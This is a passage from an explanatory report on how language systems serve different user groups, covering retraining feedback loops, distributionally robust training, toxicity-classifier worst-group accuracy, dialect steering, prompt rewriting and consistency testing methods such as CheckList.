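Now suppose the first group has 174 users and the second has 142, by chance. Retraining moves θ to (174 − 142) / 316, or about 0.10. The first group's error falls to (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second's rises to (0.10 + 1)² = 1.21. About 45% of the first group stays, compared with 30% of the second. After new users arrive, the groups have about 178 and 142 users, so the next retraining moves θ a little further towards +1.

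While the groups are nearly equal, the difference between them grows by about 10% each round. In the long run, θ approaches +1. The first group's error approaches zero and the second's approaches 4. At an error of 4, only about 2% of the second group's users stay from one round to the next. The model began with equal errors and always minimised the average error for its current users, but it ended up serving only one group.

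Hashimoto and colleagues give a general condition for when this happens. If K groups have equal sizes and equal errors, the balance is unstable when

s > K × (1 − ν) / |ν′|

Here s measures how strongly retraining shifts the groups' errors when the mix of users changes. The share of users who stay is ν, and |ν′| is how quickly that share falls as error rises. In the example, s is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so even a tiny imbalance grows.

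The balance can be stable if users leave faster. With ν(R) = e^(−1.5R), the right-hand side would be about 4.6 and a small imbalance would fade, because new arrivals, who come equally from both groups, would make up more of the user base. But if the error were the distance from θ instead of the squared distance, no retention function could keep the balance stable. ERM would then choose the median, which jumps to the larger group's ideal answer as soon as the groups differ in size.

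A later theoretical paper, *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024), gives a similar example that starts with groups of 70% and 30%. After repeated retraining, only the larger group remains.

### Protecting groups without knowing who is in them

Developers often can't measure each group's error directly, because many services don't record which group each user belongs to, and the developer may not know which groups matter. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and consider only mixtures within a certain distance of the current data.

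They measure this distance by the chi-square divergence. If P is the current data and Q is another mixture of the same cases, it is

D(Q, P) = average over P of (q/p − 1)²

where q/p is how many times more common a case is in Q than in P. The robust error is the highest average error over all mixtures Q for which D(Q, P) is no more than a chosen radius r.

If a group makes up a fifth of users, a case can be at most five times as common within the group as in the whole data, because the group supplies a fifth of that data. The divergence between the group and the whole is therefore at most (5 − 1)² = 16. With r = 16, the permitted mixtures include every group that makes up at least a fifth of users, whoever its members are. No such group can have a higher error than the worst mixture, so lowering the robust error lowers the upper limit on each group's error.

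In general, if the smallest group has a share of at least α, the radius is (1/α − 1)². The developer has to assume a value for α but needs no group labels.

Nobody could check every possible mixture one by one. An equivalent formula, called the dual, replaces them with a single threshold η:

robust error = minimum over η of [C × √(average of max(ℓ − η, 0)²) + η]

Here ℓ is the loss, or error, on one case, and C is a constant that grows as the assumed smallest group gets smaller. Any case with a loss below η contributes zero to the average. If η is 0.5, for example, losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1. The worst mixture leaves out cases that the model already handles well, because including them would lower its average error. Developers can try different values of η and train the model to minimise the average of max(ℓ − η, 0)², which requires only a small change to ordinary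 training code.

The bound is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss, because the worst mixture is then the worst-served group. It can be very loose when errors are scattered within groups, especially if each answer counts only as right or wrong. The imaginary systems A and B both get 10% of answers wrong. If the smallest group is a tenth of users, the permitted mixtures include one that consists entirely of wrong answers. The robust error is therefore 100% for both systems, which doesn't show that A is fairer, although the true worst-group error is 10% for A and 28% for B.

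A high loss can also come from a mislabelled example or one that somebody planted to disrupt training. DRO gives these examples extra weight because they look like data from a badly served minority. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their method is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the group it protects may not be one that has suffered discrimination.

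They also prove that, if the robust error stays low enough in every round and enough new users from each group keep arriving, no group's share will fall below the assumed minimum. They admit that this condition is hard to verify in practice. In a simulation with two groups, ERM began with similar, high accuracy for both, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

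### The autocomplete experiment

To test the idea on language, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in AAE and Standard American English. They used five mixtures, with AAE making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets. For each mixture, they trained one model with ERM and one with DRO. The models were simple by current standards, since they predicted each word from only the previous word.

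The researchers collected feedback from 1,000 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant copied ten tweets, either all in AAE or all in standard English, by clicking an on-screen keyboard that suggested words. They then rated how happy they were with the task from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers used the rating to measure satisfaction and the yes-or-no answer to measure retention.

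With DRO, median satisfaction for the AAE group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the standard English group. Participants' comments suggest they valued good suggestions for slang more than suggestions for common words, which would explain why the AAE group ended up more satisfied than the standard English group.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that DRO kept AAE speakers using a product. The experiment grouped people by the tweets they were given to copy, regardless of the dialect they spoke. An AAE speaker writing to a friend might care more about a bad suggestion, or might ignore it. Saying yes to a question about future use is also much easier than coming back, and answers to the satisfaction question could have reflected feelings about the pay or the slow keyboard.

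The researchers also simulated the changes over time. They estimated satisfaction and retention for the five mixtures, interpolated between them, and used the update rule to calculate how the user base would change. Nobody actually left, and no model was retrained on the people who remained. The experiment therefore supports the claim that DRO can improve suggestions for an underrepresented dialect, but the researchers assumed the feedback loop and didn't test it.

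### Does the loop apply to today's assistants?

Disparity amplification occurs only if poor service makes a group use the system less, the lost use reduces the data available for training, and the next model serves that group worse as a result. An autocomplete system or speech recogniser that learns mainly from its own users could meet all three conditions.

The link is weaker for chatbots built on large language models, which learn mostly from text on the web. If every Yoruba speaker stopped using a chatbot, the Yoruba text already on the web would still be there. A large model can also learn to respond differently to different dialects or languages, unlike the model that had to give everyone the same number, so improving it for one group doesn't have to make it worse for another.

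If a developer uses conversations or ratings to refine a model, poorly served users who leave will have less influence on it. The developer may also spend less on languages that bring in few customers. Both effects could make the system improve more slowly for these users without making it worse in absolute terms.

People use AI less in countries where it works less well in the main language. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, analysed Microsoft data on 147 countries and economies. In countries whose main language has little online text, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Much of that difference reflects wealth and infrastructure. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the researchers estimated that use in these countries was 2.1 percentage points lower than it would otherwise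 have been, about a fifth of its actual level.

The paper concludes that language independently reduces adoption, which is plausible but stronger than the evidence allows. The countries may differ in other ways, such as literacy, and two of the four statistical methods gave ranges that just included zero. The classification of countries is also rough. For instance, French is the official language of both Benin and Ivory Coast, but the study puts Benin in the high-resource group and Ivory Coast in the low-resource one.

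These figures also can't distinguish people who left from people who never started. In terms of the update rule, the problem may be fewer arrivals rather than lower retention. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of AI users grew by 17% in countries with low-resource languages and 23% elsewhere, but Misra and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the adjusted gap. The data therefore don't show amplification, though one year is too short to rule it out.

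Other users adapt by switching to English. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 54,841 users of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. For each country, they compared the share of users who wrote mainly in English with the estimated share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas, English was generally less common among Copilot users than in the population, while in Asia and Africa it was more common.

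People rarely used a language other than English if models scored below about 65% in it on a multilingual knowledge test. Above that level, use generally rose with the score. The average score was 64.6% for the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% for the African languages tested. African languages were almost absent from the conversations studied.

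This looks like the same kind of adaptation as changing one's accent for a voice assistant, and it affects the data in a similar way. A Hausa speaker who writes in English remains a user but supplies no Hausa. But the study is descriptive, and early adopters may simply have known more English than their neighbours. It also excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it can't show how many people tried the chatbot in their own language and gave up.

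South Korea offers some evidence that better performance brings in people whom poor performance had kept away. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) ranks the country 18th for AI use, up from 25th six months earlier, and attributes the rise partly to models that handle Korean better. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that use grew by 4.8 percentage points to 30.7%, and that GPT-4o scored 75 on the Korean university entrance exam, where the earlier GPT-3.5 had scored 16. But the government was promoting AI over the same period, and new consumer features had proved popular, so it is unclear how much the models' better Korean contributed.

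Recent models have also improved in languages whose speakers use them little. As described earlier, the gap between English and 14 African languages was about 10 points smaller for Gemma 3 27B than for Gemma 2 27B. Low use may have slowed this improvement, but it evidently didn't prevent it.

Daepp and Slaughter propose treating the release of improved models as a natural experiment. If a new model is much better in one language and its use then rises more in that language than in others, better performance is a likely cause. Testing for disparity amplification would also require following a badly served group through several rounds of retraining, to see whether losing data from members who left made the next model worse for those who stayed.

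## Which methods raise performance for the worst-served groups?

Training a model to reduce its worst group's error rather than its average error can raise that group's accuracy by 10 points or more. On one toxic-comment detection test, worst-group accuracy rose from 56% to about 70%, while average accuracy fell by about 2 points. This evidence comes from small classifiers built between 2019 and 2022. Newer methods for large language models mostly change the prompt or the model's internal activity. They have made answers more alike across groups, but few of their tests show whether the worst-served group got more correct answers.

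### Training on the worst group's error

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a widely used method called group DRO. Unlike the chi-square version of DRO, it needs a label showing which group each training example belongs to. It looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g)

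Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Training repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, pick a training example from it and calculate the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × ℓ), where η is a chosen step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust θ to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

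Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, η is 0.5, and the losses are 0.2 for the first group and 1.0 for the second. After one update for each group, the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60, so the second group has more influence on the next change to the model. An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the group with the worst average loss at each step, which made training less stable.

Large networks need more than group DRO, because they can memorise their training data. The training loss is then close to zero for every group, including the worst one, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with BERT on the inference dataset MultiNLI. They formed six groups by combining the three possible answers with the presence or absence of a negation word. The smallest group was entailments with a negation word, where a model that treats "never" as a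 sign of contradiction gets the answer wrong.

| Training method | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data | Average, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, full training | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO, full training | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| ERM, stopped early | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Stopping early leaves the model with some training errors, and the training objective then determines which groups they fall on. A strong penalty on large parameter values can have the same effect, as it did on photographs of birds, though not for BERT. But with ERM, the penalty cut worst-group accuracy on the photographs from 60.0% to 21.3%, so limiting memorisation without changing the objective can badly hurt the smallest group.

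### Comments that mention an identity

The best-known language test for these methods is CivilComments, a collection of comments on online articles. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, has about 450,000 comments, and at least ten crowd workers reviewed each one for toxicity. Labels also show whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Because these labels cover the identities mentioned in a comment rather than the identity of its author, the dataset only indirectly tests how well a system serves its users.

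Classifiers misjudge these comments because the training data links some identities with toxicity, so they learn to treat a mention of those identities as a sign of it. They may then mistake a harmless question about what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing for a toxic one. *WILDS* therefore splits the comments on each identity into toxic and non-toxic, and reports the lowest accuracy among the resulting 16 groups. The split matters because, as in the test of moral judgements, equal accuracy can hide different kinds of mistake.

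The *WILDS* researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, in several ways.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal weight for toxic and non-toxic comments | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO, with toxic and non-toxic comments as the groups | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Group DRO, with each group also split by whether it mentions Black people | 89.9% | 70.0% |

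Most of the improvement came from giving more weight to toxic comments, which are a minority of the data. Simple reweighting did as well as group DRO. Adding identity to the groups made no significant difference. It helped slightly with comments about Black people but reduced accuracy on some others, such as non-toxic comments about LGBTQ people.

Group DRO without identity groups also failed to stop the model from using identity mentions as a shortcut for detecting toxicity. The model still flagged 28% of harmless comments that mentioned Black people, compared with 7% of those that mentioned Christians. It missed 20% of toxic comments that mentioned Black people and 31% of those that mentioned Christians. Some of these differences may come from the labels, since annotators may disagree more about comments on certain identities.

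### Methods that need fewer group labels

Group labels are expensive and can be sensitive. A crowd worker can see whether a comment mentions a religion, but a company that wanted to protect speakers of a dialect would have to ask users about their background or guess it. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that misusing guessed labels raises ethical problems.

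Reweighting by group still needs group labels, but it is simpler than group DRO because each group's weight is fixed in advance. It can lower worst-group accuracy when a group is very small. On MultiNLI, weighting all six groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM. Sagawa and colleagues found that the model fitted the rarest group extremely closely at the expense of the others.

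Retraining only the last layer needs far fewer labels. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Its accuracy for the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The model had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. They therefore kept the rest of the network and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group.

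Another approach infers the groups from a model's errors. *Just Train Twice* (2021) first trains a model normally, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut makes most of its errors where the shortcut fails, so these examples should come largely from minority groups. The method needs group labels only for a smaller validation set, which developers use to choose the training settings.

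Kirichenko and colleagues compared the methods using BERT.

| Method | Data that needs group labels | CivilComments: worst group | CivilComments: average | MultiNLI: worst group | MultiNLI: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 55.6% | 92.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| *Just Train Twice* | Validation | 69.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% | 78.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 70.1% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 82.1% |
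| Group DRO | Training and validation | 69.9% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

On CivilComments, the three alternatives to ERM have worst-group accuracies within a point of each other, but last-layer retraining lowers average accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 1 point for *Just Train Twice*. On MultiNLI, *Just Train Twice* has the lowest average accuracy, and group DRO has the highest worst-group accuracy.

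Inferring groups from errors has two weaknesses. If the first model memorises its training data, it makes few errors from which to infer groups. Like chi-square DRO, the method can also treat mislabelled examples as minority cases, which could be especially harmful where annotators disagree about how to label comments on an identity.

Last-layer retraining depends on the earlier layers keeping the useful information. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that this information can disappear before the last layer, and reports better worst-group accuracy from retraining a classifier on features from all layers. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that retrained models could still depend on shortcuts. *Improved Group Robustness via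 Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) notes that group DRO can also overfit small groups, and proposes training the main network and the last layer on separate parts of the data.

### What later comparisons found

In a larger comparison, *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The methods helped with some kinds of shift between groups but not others. Choosing the model version with the best accuracy on its worst class, such as toxic comments, worked surprisingly well without group labels. This fits the CivilComments results, where balancing the two classes produced most of the gain.

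They also found that improving worst-group accuracy can worsen other measures, including precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments about a group are toxic. One filter catches 56 of them and wrongly flags 27 harmless comments. Its accuracy is 56% on toxic comments, lower than on harmless ones, and its precision is 67%. Another filter catches 75 and wrongly flags 180, which raises the lower accuracy to 75% but reduces precision to 29%. The second filter would be much less useful to moderators and to the people whose harmless comments it flagged.

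Giving a group more training data doesn't always help either. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed number of examples and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on chest X-rays of older patients was about the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. Accuracy on skin images from one source was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning data included none. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor its low initial accuracy reliably predicted whether more data would help.

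Their explanation is that a group's share matters when the pretrained model represents that group differently from others. They prove part of this, showing that under certain assumptions, changing two groups' shares can't greatly change their accuracy if the model represents the groups in nearly the same way. In Yang's dialect experiment, described earlier, African American English (AAE) could be distinguished from standard English inside a model more than 99% of the time. That makes AAE a plausible candidate for extra data, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the data would help.

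### Dialect data and activation steering

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares extra training on AAE with activation steering, a method that changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Six open models chose between an AAE and a standard English continuation of a real AAE tweet. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". A model with this preference may replace users' wording when it continues or edits their text.

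For the extra training, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, on continuations in the same dialect as the text before them. For steering, they ran 7,000 tweets through each model in both AAE and standard English. At each layer of the network they subtracted the standard version's activations from the AAE version's, then averaged the differences to get a "dialect direction", v. When the model is in use, they add this direction to its activations h:

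h′ = h + β × w × v

β is the overall strength, and w is the layer's share of it. To choose the layers, they corrupted the AAE words in an input, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and kept the four layers whose restoration shifted the model most towards the AAE continuation.

The table shows how often the models chose the AAE continuation after AAE text.

| Model | Unchanged | Trained on matching continuations | Steered |
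|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering barely changed the models' choices after standard English text, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics moved by at most 2.5 points. Phi-3's perplexity on standard English, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 19.4%, compared with less than 5% for the other models. Three native AAE speakers from the research team compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the original better 9.8% of the time.

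These are real gains in matching a user's dialect, but they don't show that AAE speakers would get more accurate answers. The models also became more likely to assign the same sentiment to AAE and standard versions of a tweet, but two matching labels can both be wrong. Since AAE speakers tend to give lower ratings to chatbots that use more AAE, steering seems better suited to continuing a user's text than to answering questions. Steering also needs access to a model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

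The evidence for adding data in other languages is less direct. It consists mainly of correlations between the amount of text in a language and accuracy in that language. The Irish speech recognition study also found unequal accuracy even with balanced dialect data.

### More reasoning and majority voting

Extra reasoning at run time greatly improved GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*, but that test did not compare groups of users. Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the dialect gap in Yang's experiment, where even GPT-5.5 remained about 3 points less accurate in AAE. These studies did not test whether still more reasoning would narrow such gaps.

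In majority voting, the system paraphrases a question several times, answers each version and returns the most common answer. If a model has an independent 60% chance of getting each of five versions right, the majority will be right 68% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, this falls to 32%. Voting makes the answers more consistent in both cases, but it can lower accuracy for a group whose questions the model usually gets wrong.

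*Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) tested voting on a task that asks whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Llama 2 13B rewrote each question as if a white woman, a white man, a Black woman or a Black man had asked it, and a second model answered. Without voting, accuracy was 60% for the "Black woman" versions and 70% to 75% for the others. Voting reduced the largest divergence between the groups' answers from 0.16 to about 0.09, where zero means identical patterns of answers. The paper doesn't report accuracy after voting, so answers to the "Black woman" versions may have become more similar to the others without becoming more accurate.

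### Rewriting prompts in neutral language

Zhong and colleagues also tried removing signs of style and identity from a prompt before the model answers it. Their methods reduced the largest divergence in the study from 0.28 to 0.22. This is weak evidence for neutral rewriting, because the users were simulated and some were caricatures. One "Black woman" version begins "Hey girl". As printed, it leaves out the age, occupation and working hours of the man whose income the model has to predict, and ends with the rewriting model's refusal to do the task. The "white man" version keeps these facts. Zhong and colleagues attribute the wrong prediction to style, but the missing facts are at least as good an explanation.

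The comparison before and after rewriting has another flaw. In the neutral condition, the researchers asked for a question asked by "another person" instead of one written "as if it was asked by a black female". This change would make the groups' prompts more alike even if the neutral rewriting did nothing, so the result doesn't show that rewriting helps people who actually write differently.

Rewriting can also damage a user's message. Changing "he be walking to school" to "he is walking to school" loses the meaning that he does so regularly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that translating AAE into standard English beforehand erases the dialect without removing the bias against it. The loss matters less in a mathematics problem than in a story or a personal statement, where the user also wants to keep the wording.

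### Removing only irrelevant identity

A more selective method, presented by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, leaves most of the user's wording alone. The system finds statements about identity in a prompt and asks a language model whether each one affects the answer. It removes the irrelevant ones and answers the edited question. It can then adapt the style of the answer to the user, but it returns the neutral answer if a check finds that the meaning has changed.

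They tested the first two stages with 18 identities, such as "high school", "Muslim" and "unemployed", on three models and four benchmarks. For each model they calculated

bias = average over identities of |score for that identity − average score|

This measure fell by 77% on average. By comparison, instructing the model to ignore the user's identity worked unevenly and increased the measure by 32% on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

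The 77% reduction is large in relative terms, but most of the original differences were small. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama 3.3 70B's average deviation fell from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.15. The largest reduction was from about 4.5 points to 0.25, for the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B on a set of hard general-knowledge questions.

The method did not reduce the quality of answers. Llama 3.3 scored 80.5% on TruthfulQA with the method, compared with 80.3% when prompts contained no identity. The researchers had also found that the model's internal signs of whether an answer was true stayed nearly constant across identities, even when its answers changed. This suggests that the identity affected how the model used its knowledge, and explains why removing the identity could restore accuracy.

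People who checked 500 rewrites agreed with 98.8% of them, but the mistakes could matter. The system removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, which changes the question. The method covers only identities that users state outright, so it would not help someone whose dialect reveals their background. It also needs extra model calls for every question that mentions an identity.

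### The levelling down objection

Differences between groups can shrink because the worse-off group does better or because everyone else does worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the second case "levelling down" and argues that strict measures of group fairness have led to avoidable harm. System B, described at the start of this report, would pass any test of equal accuracy if its accuracy for the larger group fell from 92% to 72%. If each of the 900 people in that group asked one question, they would get 180 fewer right answers, and the smaller group would gain nothing.

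Some egalitarians would reply that equality has value in itself, so the new system is better in one respect even if it is worse overall. The paper cites the philosopher Brown, who argues that critics must explain what "better in a respect" means before the objection can succeed. The egalitarian reply has some force where people compete, as when a system grades essays for a limited number of places. It is much harder to defend for a medical chatbot, where one patient gains nothing from another's bad advice.

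A developer who aims to maximise worst-group accuracy gains nothing by lowering the larger group's accuracy. System B's worst-group accuracy stays at 72% when the larger group's accuracy falls. The score improves only if the system gets more answers right for the worst-served group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that, when the groups are demographic, this goal is the same as minimax fairness, which means making the worst group's error as small as possible.

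But this goal doesn't penalise levelling down either, since the two versions of system B tie. Average accuracy can break the tie. A harder problem is that any loss to other groups is acceptable under this goal if the worst-served group gains even slightly. Suppose a change to system B raised the smaller group's accuracy from 72% to 73% and cut the larger group's from 92% to 80%. Worst-group accuracy would improve, but the smaller group would get one more right answer and the larger group 108 fewer.

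Sagawa and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they set group DRO to put extra emphasis on small groups. On the bird photographs, moderate emphasis raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Too much emphasis improved performance on the smaller groups but worsened it on the larger ones.

Measures that only compare groups, such as those in *Prompt Fairness* and Zhang and colleagues' study, ignore how good the answers are overall, so a method can score better by making answers worse for the better-served groups. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by also comparing accuracy with accuracy on prompts that mention no identity.

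## How can consistency be tested before and after deployment?

Suppose a city council wants a chatbot to advise residents on welfare benefits. Published benchmarks can't show whether it is good enough, because they don't cover the local rules or how local people write. The council needs to run its own tests, on prepared questions before deployment and on real use afterwards.

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, set out a procedure for this before chatbots were in wide use. They define reliability as engineers do, as how well a system performs its functions under specified conditions. The council must therefore describe who will use the chatbot and how they write, instead of treating unusual writing as noise. The framework, called DOCTOR, has six steps:

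1. Define the reliability requirements.
2. Operationalise the dimensions, which means turning each kind of variation into a set of possible edits.
3. Construct the tests.
4. Test the system and report the results.
5. Observe the system in use.
6. Refine the requirements and the tests.

### Choosing what to vary

A dimension is one way in which real input varies. It can be a general feature of language such as spelling, a quirk of the task, or a sensitive attribute such as gender or disability. It also has to be specific enough that a tester knows what to change, such as "gender pronouns" rather than just "gender". The council could sensibly start with dialect, spelling and formality.

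The council must also decide which variations the chatbot should ignore. Tan and colleagues give the example of automated essay marking in Singapore, where many students don't speak English at home. A grammatical mistake should lower the mark in a grammar test but not in a history essay. Similarly, the chatbot should ignore a misspelling of "benefit" but not a change in the applicant's savings.

No team can test everything, so Tan and colleagues want advocates for the people affected to help choose the priorities and the pass marks. Claimants and advice workers may know which mistakes do the most harm. Someone wrongly told that they don't qualify may never apply, while someone wrongly told that they do may only lose an afternoon filling in a form. The council could set a stricter limit on wrongly telling people they don't qualify.

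### Average and worst cases

An average-case test takes the mean score across several realistic versions of each question, while a worst-case test keeps only the lowest score. Suppose the council writes 100 questions in five wordings each. The chatbot answers all five wordings correctly for 80 questions, four of the five for 15 questions, and none for the other 5.

average-case accuracy = (80 × 1 + 15 × 0.8 + 5 × 0) / 100 = 92%

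worst-case accuracy = 80 / 100 = 80%

Tan and colleagues recommend defining the threshold as the relative drop from the average case to the worst case, which here is 13%. As with other measures of decline, a chatbot that performed equally poorly on every wording would pass, so the council also needs a minimum accuracy for each group.

An average-case test should use each edit about as often as it occurs in real life. For example, when *DialectLLM* converts a conversation to British English, there is a 60% chance that it uses the rule that changes "call" to "ring". In a worst-case test, the edits only need to be possible.

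Tan and colleagues describe worst-case results as a lower bound on performance, which is too strong if testers try only some of the possible edits. If a chatbot had an independent 98% chance of answering each wording of a question correctly, it would get every wording right for 90% of questions when tested on five wordings, but for only 36% when tested on 50. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the testers searched equally hard. Because many chatbots also vary between identical runs, testers should repeat the original wording as often as they try edits. The share of questions answered correctly on every repeat, called pass^k, shows how much of the drop would have happened without any edits.

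### Simple tests first

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, the method behind the simple tests of single skills described earlier. Testers make a grid with language skills as rows and three types of test as columns, then fill in as many cells as they can.

| Type of test | What it checks | Example for a benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A simple case with a known answer | "I claimed on 10 May and moved on 3 May. Which came first?" |
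| Invariance | An edit that should not change the answer | Change the applicant's name |
| Directional expectation | An edit that should move the answer a known way | Raise the applicant's savings; the estimated payment should not rise |

The last two types don't need a correct answer for every question, because they compare the system's answers before and after an edit. Templates also make it quick to produce many examples.

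Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test commercial software from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classified opinions as positive, negative or neutral. All three systems failed at least 90% of tests like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which is not a negative opinion. Changing a place name altered between 7% and 21% of their judgements. These systems are now several generations old, but the method still works because it requires only a system's inputs and outputs.

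Tan and colleagues object that people write most CheckList examples by hand and can't guess which inputs will cause a complex model to fail, so the results may be too favourable. DOCTOR adds an automated search for such inputs. However, there is better evidence that CheckList is useful. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. Tan and colleagues support DOCTOR with only argument and two hypothetical examples. The council could reasonably start with CheckList, because if its chatbot fails simple questions, it doesn't yet need to search for hard ones.

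### Checking that an edit keeps the same answer

If 5% of the edits in a consistency test change the right answer and nobody notices, a perfect chatbot will score only 95%. A tiny edit can do this in benefits advice, where "I work less than 16 hours a week" and "I work 16 hours a week" may lead to different entitlements.

When automated attacks edit a text, readers often disagree with the label that the testers expected. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults judged whether texts were positive or negative. They gave the expected answer for 89% of the original texts but only 72% of the edited ones.

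Newer edits to test questions preserve meaning better, but still imperfectly. For *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), five students checked 800 questions to which a model had added distracting text. They judged that 91% to 99% of the questions, depending on the dataset, still had the same answer. Experts who checked samples for *Brittlebench* (2026) found that the vast majority of edits kept the information needed for the answer. Exceptions included edits that split up "greater than" or deleted a small word such as "of" from a description of a quantity.

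*DecisionRobust* (2026) describes a stricter check. Two language models answer each edited question without seeing the expected answer, and the question stays in only if both give that answer. People then review every edited text. In a dialect test, models that misunderstand the dialect could reject valid questions and leave the easy ones, so the council should have a person review whatever the models reject.

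### Synthetic dialect and natural speech

The earlier finding that rule-based imitations of dialect understate the loss of accuracy comes from *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, by Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024). They hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 problems. The speakers checked one another's work for naturalness, and people who did not speak AAE checked that the essential facts were still there. The researchers also used GPT-4o to flag problems that may have lost information, and a person reviewed each flagged problem.

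When models answered directly, their average accuracy fell from 59.7% on the standard versions to 52.9% on the rewritten ones. Rules that inserted AAE grammar lowered accuracy less, even when they made the most changes. One reason is that the speakers had changed whole phrases, such as using "wrap it up" where the standard version referred to encoding an answer. GPT-4o also misread "you gon' write a python function" as a general statement instead of an instruction. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the drop is out of date, but grammatical rules will still miss this kind of phrasing.

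Synthetic text can also contain too much dialect. Of the 100 interview excerpts that De Timmerman and colleagues used, 37 had none of the five AAE features they looked for. The most common feature, leaving out "is" or "are", appeared in only 32 of 500 turns. The researchers had chosen interviewers who knew the speakers well, because people often shift towards standard English with strangers. Residents may shift even further when they write to a council.

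A test with dialect features in every sentence could therefore be useful as a worst case, but it would represent typical messages poorly. To test average performance, the council would do better to collect real messages from residents, with their permission, in a small pilot.

### How many test cases does each group need?

If a chatbot gets a share p of n test questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is

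margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy, a test of 50 questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and a test of 1,000 has a margin of about 2. The margin is wider for a difference between two groups. If the chatbot scores 90% for one group and 80% for another, with 50 different questions each, the 10-point gap has a margin of about 14 points, so it could be due to chance.

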